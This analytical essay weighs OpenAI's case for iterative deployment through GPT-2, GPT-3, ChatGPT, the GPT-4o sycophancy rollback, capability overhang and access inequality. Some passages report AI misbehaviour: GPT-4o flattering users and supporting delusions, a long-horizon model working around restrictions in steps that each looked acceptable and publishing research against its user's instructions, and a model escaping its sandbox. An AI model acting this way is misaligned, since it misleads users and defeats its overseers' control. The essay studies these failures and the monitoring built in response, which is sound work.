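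A track record can help estimate the second percentage, the chance of hearing the claim when it is false. Developers' statements about their own models that included a date have mostly come true, sometimes late, so a new one deserves a fair amount of weight. Claims without dates have no such record, because nobody can say which of them have failed. Altman's "confident we know how to build AGI" has no date, so it should leave a reader believing roughly what the technical evidence already supported.

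## How release in steps is meant to make AI safer

In *Reflections*, Altman also defended releasing AI in steps, partly on safety grounds. The safety argument is that people use a product in ways its makers did not foresee, and some faults appear only then. OpenAI (2024), in a comment to a US government agency on open weights, repeated its earlier view that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". By this reasoning, a developer that released nothing until it had a very powerful system would face all the unforeseen uses and faults at once, in the most dangerous system it had built.

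### The feedback loop

In iterative deployment, a developer tests a model, releases it to some users and watches what happens. When the developer finds a failure that the tests missed, it corrects or withdraws the model and adds a test for that failure. Once the model passes, the developer gives more people access. To see what each step needs, suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about mixing medicines in one in every 10,000 conversations, and its developer doesn't know.

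Testing comes first, and it works best when a tester thinks of the right question. If a fault involving medicines appears in one of every 10,000 conversations, testers who hold 1,000 conversations on varied subjects have a 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%, chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who thinks to ask about medicines might find it in an afternoon.

Next, the developer lets 10,000 people try the chatbot. If each holds ten conversations, the dangerous advice should turn up about ten times, provided that these people use the chatbot much as later users will. But if most of them are programmers, they may ask about little except code. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models, proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, so that a wider range of uses comes to light. Outside auditors could then also report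 unflattering results without fearing that the developer would end their access.

Someone still has to notice ten bad answers among 100,000 conversations. Users may not complain, because a person who gets bad advice about medicines often doesn't know that it is bad. Users who mean harm will try to hide what they are doing. The developer therefore needs to see how people use the model, which it can do when it runs the model on its own computers, and it needs staff or software looking for the right signs.

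To correct the fault, the developer needs control of the model and an earlier version to fall back on. A correction can't undo permanent harm that the fault has already caused. The developer can then write, say, 300 questions about medicines and put them to every later model, which is useful if later models fail in similar ways. Training a model on those questions may teach it those answers and little else, so a careful developer keeps some of them only for testing.

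A statistical rule of thumb helps with the last step, widening access. If a failure does not occur in *n* independent trials, one can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*. After 30,000 conversations without dangerous advice, the developer can be fairly sure that the rate is now below one in 10,000. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Even if each user held only one conversation a week, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 50,000 failures a week. A small trial can reveal common failures but can't rule out rare ones, so the developer has to keep watching for them as the audience grows.

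*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. The developer may not have that long. Stability AI at first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted version, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

### GPT-2 in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write a fairly coherent page of text, but declined to release it. The company explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released a much smaller version, with 124 million parameters, and said its decision was an experiment and might be wrong. MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers considered the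 decision a smart precaution and others considered it a publicity stunt.

In May OpenAI adopted what it called "staged release", the gradual release of a family of models. It published a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the experiment, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain that the nine months gave the company time to study each size before releasing the next, and gave others time to prepare.

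OpenAI also let four research institutions study the larger versions before the public had them. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text the models had written. OpenAI reports average scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the model with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for the one with 774 million and 6.91 for the full model. The last doubling in size had raised the score only slightly, which made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. The comparison came from a survey that included the unreleased model, so OpenAI could have made it without publishing any version.

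Other findings were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI built a program that detected about 95% of text from the full model, but in August it had estimated that a detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate in real use. If one post in 100 were machine-written, a detector that was wrong 5% of the time would flag more human posts than machine-written ones.

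To look for misuse of GPT-2, OpenAI watched public forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Some users discussed misusing the model, but they showed little technical understanding, and interest had faded by the middle of May. By November the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues draw only limited conclusions from this, because state-backed groups and sophisticated criminals don't plan their operations on public forums. They also concede that secrecy was no longer workable, since motivated people could rebuild the model from what OpenAI had already published. By August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had done so.

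The GPT-2 release followed the first half of the loop quite well, with tests, a small first step and a serious attempt to watch for trouble. But OpenAI published the weights of each version, so it could not have withdrawn any of them if trouble had come. The lack of observed trouble after each stage was also weak evidence about the next one, because a spammer who finds a small model too incoherent to be useful will wait for a bigger one.

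### From paid access to a doctrine

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-3, in a way it could reverse. From June 2020 customers could use the model through a programming interface (an API), while the weights stayed on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI (2020) began with a private trial, reviewed each customer's application before it went live, and cut off those who used the model for harassment or spam. It gave three reasons for this arrangement. Sales would help pay for its research, few organisations could run such a large model themselves, and the company could respond to misuse more easily. Safety and revenue both favoured paid access, so the decision shows little about how OpenAI would choose between them.

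Two years later, *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) described what OpenAI had found. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it stopped hundreds of people attempting a much wider range of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had also limited the length of GPT-3's answers because it worried about long fake articles. A trial with a few customers showed that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts might be the greater danger. Laboratory tests could not easily have revealed this, because the mistake was about what people would want to do with the model.

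OpenAI also found that existing academic tests often did not reflect the risks it saw in practice, so it wrote new ones. It admitted that it had been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse it had no policy for. The figure of "hundreds" includes only the people OpenAI caught, so it doesn't show how many were missed. Keeping the weights private clearly helped, though. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI reported that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models. With open weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without OpenAI knowing.

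ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) wrote that it was releasing the chatbot to get feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses. It called ChatGPT "the latest step" in its iterative deployment, in a passage VentureBeat quoted at the time, and credited lessons from GPT-3 with reducing harmful and untruthful answers. GPT-3 had first been limited to a small group of approved users, but the general public could try ChatGPT for free from the start.

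By 2023, OpenAI was treating release in steps as a general policy for AGI. That year, it argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". It hoped to avoid having only "one shot to get it right" by deploying less powerful systems first. It also said it would change its plans significantly if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. Aleksander Madry, who worked on catastrophic risks at OpenAI, told the US Senate that releasing AI in steps had driven much of the company's understanding of AI safety.

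OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, gives the fullest statement of the argument. The company wrote that it now expected the first AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, whereas it used to picture a sudden moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. Under the older view, today's systems would be useful mainly as practice for that moment. Under the newer one, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so OpenAI concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The document also mentions giving society time to adapt and spreading the benefits, but its safety argument depends on the assumption that AI advances in steps small enough for lessons from one system to apply to the next.

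For the premise to be true, AI's failures must change gradually, and steady progress on tests doesn't guarantee that. Someone who has studied water only up to 98 °C will not be ready for it to boil at 100 °C. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, makes a similar objection in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He agrees with releasing current models step by step, but he thinks that AI has already gone through several abrupt changes and that more are coming. He worries most about a change that makes old precautions fail and failures more dangerous at the same time. In his view, iterative deployment is a good policy only if developers use it partly to find out when to stop.

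OpenAI's earlier document fits his worry better than the later one does. In 2023 the company thought that an AGI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even a slow transition would probably be fast in its final stages. Developers would then have the least time to apply lessons from earlier releases in those final stages, when the lessons mattered most.

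### The dispute over GPT-2

The 2025 document used GPT-2 as its example of the old way of thinking. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected strongly. He had co-written the original announcement of GPT-2 and the report on its staged release. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that the release "was 100% consistent" with the company's current philosophy and foreshadowed it. OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared what it learned at each step. Brundage said "None of it" when addressing how much of that caution came from expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

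OpenAI seems to have changed the wording of the passage soon after publishing it. Mowshowitz quotes a version in which belief in a sudden AGI leads to "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power", where "their" refers to today's systems. That version gives GPT-2 as the example, "when we didn't release the model". The page now has "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" and "initially didn't release". Nolan's article of 7 March 2025 already quotes "outsized", so OpenAI had apparently made that change by then. It is unclear whether Brundage's complaint prompted it.

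"Outsized" is only a little milder than "disproportionate", and both words suggest that OpenAI was more careful than GPT-2 warranted. The word "initially" matters more, because without it a reader could think OpenAI never released GPT-2. The new version still attributes the caution to a belief in sudden AGI, which was the main thing Brundage disputed.

The record supports Brundage on that point. In 2019 OpenAI justified its staged release of GPT-2 by the risk of fake news, impersonation and spam, and did not mention a sudden AGI. In its 2024 comment on open weights, OpenAI gave much the same account of these events as Brundage does, a year before the document that he said rewrote them. It described GPT-2 as an experiment with staged release, and wrote that seeing no significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish the full weights.

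OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, but some facts support its side. In February 2019 it refused to release the full model, and it did not adopt the term "staged release" until three months later, so the plan was less settled at the start than Brundage implies. The feared wave of misuse also did not appear. Jack Clark, another co-author of the GPT-2 announcement, looked back on it in a 2024 piece that Willison summarises, and warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy. But caution can be reasonable even if the danger turns out to be small, as Mowshowitz argues about GPT-2. Nobody knew in advance what would happen once the model was public, and the slow release was a way to find out.

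More seriously, Brundage feared that the new document reversed the burden of proof. With GPT-2, OpenAI held back until it had some evidence that misuse was low. Now, he worried, people with concerns would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and otherwise OpenAI would "just keep shipping".

OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised, and that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also expected that it might have to keep some models in controlled settings or limit them to trusted users. It set no rule for cases in which the measurements look good but experienced people have doubts, and it had to decide such a case less than two months later.

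### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and by the next day every user had it. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas.

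OpenAI had put the update through its usual checks, which it described a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). First it ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Then staff who knew the intended behaviour well talked to the model. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although the company also checked answers to questions on subjects such as suicide. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of ordinary users and comparing their reactions with those of users who kept the old version.

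The automated tests looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the update. None of the tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they were thinking more of its tone than of flattery. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable results over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call". In practice, the burden of proof had fallen on the people with doubts, as Brundage feared.

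The trial with ordinary users was unlikely to catch the problem, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and most people like agreement. A user who hears that her business plan is brilliant will press the thumbs-up button, even though she may later lose her savings. A larger trial helps to find rare failures, as in the example of the medicines, but here more users would have made the company more certain of the wrong conclusion.

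After the release, the company's staff spent two days watching how people used the update and reading what users wrote about it, and by Sunday they knew something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT's software gives the model before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawal was complete about five days after the release began.

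Willison (2025), who had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, compared its second to a good report on a computer outage. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability as reasons to block a release, even when the numbers look good. It would also let some volunteers try certain updates earlier and announce even small updates and their known limitations. It hadn't announced this update because it expected the change to be subtle.

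The later steps of the loop worked in this case, since OpenAI found the fault, withdrew the model and wrote new tests within days. But the original tests missed the fault and OpenAI was wrong to go ahead despite the warnings, so it discovered the fault in a product that hundreds of millions of people were using. The response was also quick partly because absurd flattery is easy to recognise and funny to share, so users reported it in large numbers. A model that made people slightly more overconfident might have stayed in use for months.

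### User data as a hidden reward

OpenAI's explanation of the cause reveals a weakness in the loop itself, because user ratings that the company had collected to learn from use helped make the model worse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on these thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

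Users can influence later models even without such a button. They post a chatbot's answers online or copy them into their software, and developers collect text from the web to train the next model. People are more likely to share answers they find useful, so the next model learns from answers that users have selected. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested how much difference this selection can make.

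The researchers gave a small open-weight model, Qwen3 4B, 1,000 planning problems in each of three domains: rearranging stacks of blocks, directing rovers on Mars, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. A computer program stood in for the users and threw away every wrong plan. If a problem had several correct plans left, the researchers kept the shortest. They trained the next version of the model on the remaining plans and repeated the process five times.

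The model solved 196% more problems in the blocks domain, 401% more in rovers and 196% more in Sokoban. In the blocks domain, the number rose from 52 to 154. When the researchers trained on all the plans instead of a selection, the fifth version solved only about 79, although it had learned from 4,017 examples rather than 356. Most of the improvement therefore came from the selection.

Corrêa and colleagues also proved that training on the selected answers is a form of reinforcement learning. In REINFORCE, a standard algorithm of this type, the model attempts *N* tasks, and the training program changes its weights in the direction

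(1/N) · Σ Rᵢ · ∇ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the model's answer to task xᵢ, p is the probability that the model gave to that answer, ∇ log p is the change in the weights that would make the answer more likely, and Rᵢ is the reward. If the reward is 1 for an answer that somebody keeps and 0 for one that nobody keeps, the discarded answers drop out of the sum. The remaining terms move the weights in the same direction as ordinary training on the kept answers, though the size of the step may differ. So when people choose which answers to keep, they are in effect setting a reward, even though nobody has written it down.

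That reward can conflict with safety training. Suppose a developer has taught a model to refuse certain dangerous requests, and users often post its helpful answers but rarely its refusals. Training a new model on those posts would give it many examples of helping and few of refusing, which would work against the developer's later safety training. Corrêa and colleagues warn of such conflicts but did not measure one. The effect could be much weaker in practice, because their experiment used a small model and a program that judged every plan correctly, whereas real web text contains answers from many models and a great deal of human writing.

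GPT-4o is the closest thing to a real example, although OpenAI added those ratings on purpose and could remove them. A developer has less control over what millions of people post. It can reduce the risk by filtering its training data and testing each new model for habits that users might reward, but both require it to guess what those habits are first.

### The long-running model

In July 2026 OpenAI described a case in which it had caught problems with a model before any public release. The model was designed to work on its own for very long periods, and about two months earlier OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited number of staff were using it under monitoring when it began to do things that existing tests had not predicted, and the company paused its use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains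 that earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, while this one often kept looking for a way around it.

Task length helps explain why the tests missed this. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of doing something unwanted at each step. The chance that it does so at least once is about 0.2% over a task of 20 steps and about 39% over 5,000 steps. A developer that tests only short tasks could see an almost perfect record and then have problems with many of the long ones. Real steps aren't independent, and a persistent model that meets an obstacle may become more likely to misbehave with each attempt, which would make short tests even less informative.

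The existing safeguards also checked only one action at a time. An employee who may spend £500 without approval can make a £5,000 purchase by splitting it into ten payments, and a manager who checks each payment separately will find nothing wrong. OpenAI found similar patterns in the model's work, where each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the overall result.

Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also found that the model became worse at remembering its instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them better. A new monitoring system now follows the whole task and can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company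 judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

This is a better example of the loop than GPT-4o. The tests failed again, but the model had few users and people were watching it closely, so the failure did less damage. However, the replay is only modest evidence that the repairs will work more widely, because it used situations the developers knew about. OpenAI also chose which failures to describe and judged their severity itself. Internal use also did not fully contain the model. In one case, the model published some of its research against the user's instructions, and by the time staff responded, outsiders had seen the work and begun to use it.

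OpenAI presents the episode as support for iterative deployment. It is good evidence for starting small, watching closely and being ready to stop, but weaker evidence for releasing models to the public, since the company learned what it needed from its own staff. The repairs also did not solve the wider problem. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

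## Gradual release, time to adapt and wide access

OpenAI's staff found the long-running model's faults without releasing it to the public. Altman's other two arguments for gradual release are that society gains time to adjust and that the benefits spread more widely. These do require public access, because people can't get used to a system they have never encountered or benefit directly from a tool they can't use. Either can happen without the other. A country might have decades to adjust to AI that enriches only a few people, or everyone might get free access to a powerful AI at once, with no time to adjust.

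### Adjusting while the stakes are low

In its 2023 plan for AGI, OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition lets people and governments see AI's good and bad effects for themselves, adjust the economy and pass laws. They can also work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". For example, a school that regrets letting pupils use a mediocre chatbot has lost a term's homework, but it can write better rules before a much stronger chatbot arrives.

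Schools and lawmakers changed their rules after ChatGPT appeared. New York City's schools blocked it in January 2023 and lifted the block in May. The European Union had been drafting its AI Act since 2021, and lawmakers added much fuller rules on general-purpose models once millions of people had tried the chatbot. Neither change seems likely to have happened if the model had existed only in a laboratory.

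If developers keep improving AI but release nothing, they build up a capability overhang, which is AI ability that already exists or could quickly be built but that the public hasn't yet seen. When it comes out, through a launch, a leak or a competitor, people face several years of progress at once. Even OpenAI had a small overhang. Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* recounts how, in August 2022, the company emailed an early customer access to the model that became GPT-4. The public got ChatGPT, with a weaker model, three months later, and GPT-4 only in March 2023.

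ChatGPT came as a shock, gaining a million users in five days, although OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for two years. Willison has collected recollections from OpenAI's staff, who were as surprised as anyone. Brockman said that none of them had been "that enamored by it". They saw the chatbot as a modest step beyond models they used every day, but it was a huge step for everyone else because it was free and people could simply talk to it. A developer that plans small steps can therefore misjudge how large a step will seem to the public, because that depends on price and design as well as on the model.

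OpenAI has since given "capability overhang" a second meaning, the gap between what AI tools can do and how people typically use them (*Ending the Capability Overhang*, 2026). This gap can last long after a release. Altman disclosed in August 2025 that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users had been using a reasoning model on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI released its first one. The share rose to 7% once GPT-5 began choosing the model for them. People adjust to the AI they use, so releasing a model gives them the chance to adjust but doesn't ensure they will.

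### What smaller steps change

Suppose AI gains 12 units of capability a year, and society can absorb 6 of them by retraining workers and rewriting laws and exam rules. One developer releases all 12 units on 1 January. Another releases one unit on the first of each month. The table shows how many units behind society is.

| Date | One release a year | Monthly releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January, first year | 12 | 1 |
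| 31 December, first year | 6 | 6 |
| 1 January, second year | 18 | 7 |
| 31 December, second year | 12 | 12 |

The yearly release causes a much bigger shock on the day, with a step of 12 units instead of 1. But in both cases society absorbs only 6 of the 12 units each year, so after ten years it is 60 units behind. Smaller steps reduce surprise without slowing the total change.

The example slightly understates the case for gradual release, because a developer can't release in January what it won't finish until December. If it saves up the year's work and releases it at the end, society starts adjusting a year late and stays 6 units further behind existing AI. Avoiding an overhang therefore gives society a head start, but one that stays the same size while the backlog grows.

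The yearly shortfall shrinks only if AI advances more slowly or society adjusts faster. Supporters of gradual release can reasonably claim that it helps society adjust faster, since most people learn more about AI by using it than by reading about it. If monthly releases raised the rate of adjustment from 6 units a year to 8, society would fall behind by 4 units a year instead of 6. Critics answer that frequent releases also make AI advance faster.

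### Release and the race

In 2023 OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the dangers that might make it change its plans. ChatGPT had arguably started to do that already. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, and Microsoft put an OpenAI model into its search engine, Bing, the next day. ChatGPT also weakened Anthropic's reason for holding back Claude. Anthropic had trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. It began offering Claude to customers in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the AI already in public use had narrowed.

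Other companies' releases had also influenced OpenAI. According to a Forbes report that Willison quotes, OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022, then changed its mind after its alternatives failed to catch on inside the company and tools such as Stable Diffusion set off a boom. Each release in this sequence seems to have made the next one happen sooner.

Faster launches don't necessarily mean faster research, because a company can rush out a model it finished months earlier. But ChatGPT probably sped up research too, because it showed investors that there was a market, and their money paid for chips and researchers. Suppose gradual release raises the pace of AI from 12 units a year to 16 and the pace of adjustment from 6 to 8. Society then falls behind by 8 units a year instead of 6, even though people are adjusting faster.

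On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, Altman emailed OpenAI's board about a plan to release a small language model, roughly as capable as GPT-3, that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to publish it before Stability AI or someone else published one. He thought the release would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models, and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email became public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Willison (2026) reproduces the passage.

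The email is awkward for OpenAI because Altman, its chief executive, had told the board that a release could keep new competitors from getting money, and a few months later the company told the public that wide access would lead to "decentralized power". The email doesn't show that OpenAI launched ChatGPT to hold back competitors, because Altman was writing about a different model, which the company did not publish at the time. It also fits badly with the race objection, since if Altman was right, giving a model away leaves fewer companies in the race. ChatGPT did not have that effect, and investors put far more money into new AI companies after its launch than before.

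Defenders of OpenAI answer the race objection by arguing that secrecy would have left the public unprepared. GPT-4 already existed when ChatGPT came out, and several competitors had models of their own. If all these companies had kept their models secret, people would have learned about this kind of AI later and from a stronger system, and schools and lawmakers would have had less time to adapt. This argument is convincing about 2022 if the work would have continued at nearly the same speed in secret. Critics doubt that it would have, since investors are less likely to fund something they have never seen.

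The reply is weaker now because hundreds of millions of people already know roughly what a chatbot can do. Each new release teaches the public less than ChatGPT did, but it can still provoke a competitor. Companies also keep some stronger models for their own use, so the public is partly adjusting to AI that is less capable than what developers already use.

### The price of the best models

The second argument for gradual release is that it spreads the benefits. In its 2023 plan, OpenAI wanted the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance to be "widely and fairly shared". Access is the easiest of these for a company to provide, because it sells access. But people can have access to AI without using it well, earning more from it or having any say in how it develops.

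Access has become much cheaper, and anyone with an internet connection can use ChatGPT for free wherever OpenAI operates. Altman wrote in February 2025 that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and gave the example of a 150-fold drop in the price per token from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024. That figure looks too high. GPT-4o launched at between a sixth and a quarter of GPT-4's original list price, which is still a large drop for little more than a year. A 150-fold drop fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model.

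The newest abilities cost more. In January 2025 OpenAI launched Operator, its first agent, for subscribers paying $200 a month. Codex, its programming agent, also went to those subscribers before it reached people paying $20. If prices fall at the rate Altman described, someone with a tenth of the money can buy the same ability about a year later. That delay could matter a great deal to a small firm competing with a large one, though it hardly matters to someone who wants help with a letter.

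Even the cheaper subscription is expensive in much of the world. At $20 a month, it takes 0.4% of an annual income of $60,000 and 10% of an income of $2,400. OpenAI acknowledges this in its comparison of countries, which counts only subscribers to the $20 plan so that everyone has the same tools. It warns that subscribers in poorer countries may be unusually keen users.

### Who uses AI, and how well

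OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT, and that countries in Latin America, Africa and Oceania are catching up with the early adopters. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that since July 2023 the number of weekly users had grown fastest in Africa and Asia, and in countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy.

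This is good news, but a gap can widen even when the country that is behind grows at a faster rate. If one country goes from 1 user per 100 people to 10, and another goes from 10 to 50, the first has grown tenfold and the second fivefold, but the gap has widened from 9 users per 100 people to 40. OpenAI's evidence for catching up in the second quarter of 2026 consists largely of changes in countries' rank, with Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rising the most, but a country can climb the ranking while falling further behind the leader.

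Anthropic's data on levels of use are less encouraging. In September 2025 Anthropic found that countries' use of Claude was strongly correlated with their income. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that use remained uneven and still tracked income per person, although levels of use in American states were becoming more alike. Tarre (2026) reported in *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* that Australia ranked first in July, with more than six times the use that its population would predict.

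The two companies' findings are compatible, since AI use can be growing fastest in poorer countries and still be well below the level in rich ones. Claude has fewer casual users than ChatGPT and a larger share of programmers, so Anthropic's figures probably exaggerate the gap in AI use as a whole. OpenAI's figures leave out organisations' accounts, and rich countries have more companies that can afford those, so its figures probably understate the gap in AI use at work.

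People also use the same product to very different extents. OpenAI measured how much reasoning its models do for each subscriber to the $20 plan. The subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as much as the median, and OpenAI's employees averaged fifteen times as much. Leading countries used three times as much per person as lagging ones. Some of the leaders were poorer countries, and Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. That may be because these countries have talented people making full use of AI, or because only the most committed users there pay $20 a month.

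This is a rough measure, because more reasoning isn't always more useful. In March, Anthropic (2026) used a measure closer to success and found that people who had used Claude for longer brought it more valuable tasks and were more likely to get a successful answer. The Decoder pointed out that this could widen existing inequalities, because early users get better results and keep improving. Some of the difference may come from who signed up first. A skilled programmer who joined in 2023 would probably have done better than a curious newcomer in 2026 even without the practice.

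Anthropic also suggests that countries with better-educated populations may gain more from AI, regardless of how many people use it. If so, giving everyone an account would still leave a gap between countries, and schooling and training would do more to close it. OpenAI reaches a similar conclusion, but it also has a commercial interest. Its paper on the overhang promotes OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers governments partnerships in education, health and data centres.

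Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies whose products it describes. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a few laboratories hold most of the data on how people use AI. It let three outside groups design studies of Claude's users and analyse the results, but it collected the data itself. Independent economists can't yet check whether the gap between countries is closing across all AI products.

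### Who earns and who decides

A person can use AI well without earning more. A translator who charges 10 cents a word and translates 2,500 words a day earns $250. With AI, she translates 5,000 words and earns $500. If every translator does the same and competition halves the price, her earnings fall back to $250 and her clients keep the savings. If the clients then start using AI themselves, she may lose the work altogether. In each case AI produces a benefit and wide access helps spread it, but the translator may not share in it.

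Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the American economy in 2030, treating each job as a bundle of tasks. In scenarios where AI raises growth to at most about twice the normal rate, wages stay flat or rise, depending on the industry, and unemployment remains within its historical range. In scenarios with growth faster than any in history, society becomes far richer, but the wages and job prospects of knowledge workers suffer. These results depend on assumptions about AI's abilities and how widely companies use it, so they aren't forecasts. But the fastest-growth scenarios are closest to what Altman describes, and in them the gains don't automatically reach everyone.

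A similar worry applies to countries. In Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025), Anthropic warns that if productivity grows more in economies that use AI heavily, the benefits "may concentrate in already-rich regions". Poorer countries have been catching up in recent decades, and AI could reverse that.

Shareholders of the AI companies stand to gain whatever happens to wages. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it capped its investors' returns, partly to share the benefits with society. The cap for the first investors was a hundred times their money, so it would have taken effect only if OpenAI became enormously valuable, which is when sharing the profits would matter most. According to Florida's complaint in a lawsuit that PPC Land describes, OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025 and is worth more than $850 billion, up from about $17 billion some years earlier.

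After the restructuring that removed the caps, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the shares, slightly fewer than Microsoft. Employees and other investors held nearly half. The foundation can spend its wealth on the public. It also kept the power to appoint the company's directors, so OpenAI didn't entirely abandon its 2023 promise of non-profit control. If OpenAI goes public, more people will be able to own part of it, but mostly those with savings to invest.

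Users have very little control over an AI tool, because a few company directors can change or withdraw it even if a billion people have access to it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it took away the older GPT-4o, which many people had grown attached to. After complaints, Altman let paying subscribers keep GPT-4o while the company considered how long to go on offering it. OpenAI listened to its customers, but the decision remained the company's.

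### Giving away the weights

Publishing a model's weights gives people fuller access to it. People can keep the model for as long as they like, adapt it to a language or trade that its developer ignored, and use it without sending their data to anyone. Other companies can offer it too, which pushes down the price. In February 2025, Altman said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open weights, but that not all his colleagues agreed and that it wasn't the company's highest priority. That August OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

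What people can do with open weights depends on their hardware. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte of memory, some thirty times as much as a top graphics card for home computers has. Most people would have to use such a model through a company that owns suitable machines. Smaller models are easier to run. By November 2026, Willison was writing about using Qwen 3.8, a model with 27 billion parameters, on his laptop.

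Open weights also give people control over only the model they have. The developer still decides whether to publish the next one, and few other organisations can afford to train a replacement. And if free models discourage investment in new competitors, as Altman supposed in his 2022 email, more people would have access to AI but fewer companies would be developing it.

The same features create the benefits and the dangers. A user who can adapt a model to a neglected language can also remove its safety training, and someone who can run it in private can also misuse it unseen. For a model that mostly writes text and simple programs, these risks seem worth taking for wider and more lasting access. They are much harder to accept for a model that can break into computer networks, because the people whose systems it attacks are harmed whether or not they wanted the model.

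### The public as test subjects

Both arguments assume that the public is willing to take part. Moti Mizrahi, a philosophy professor at the Florida Institute of Technology, objected in 2023 that nobody had asked the public. In *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, published in The Hill, he imagines a company announcing that it will deal with a drug's known safety problems through "gradual iterative deployment", so that people can get a feel for the drug as it becomes more effective. No one would take this seriously. Drug companies have to show that a product is safe and effective before they sell it, and they test it on volunteers who know the risks. Mizrahi wants the same for AI, with the burden of proof on the developer.

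Mizrahi also calls gradual release "utterly empty as a safety measure", which goes too far, since OpenAI has found and corrected faults that way. The last drug trials before approval typically involve 300 to 3,000 people, so they can miss rare harms just as a small trial of a chatbot can. Mizrahi mentions that researchers keep studying drugs in a larger population after approval. So he and OpenAI agree that some faults appear only in wide use, but disagree about how much a developer must show beforehand.

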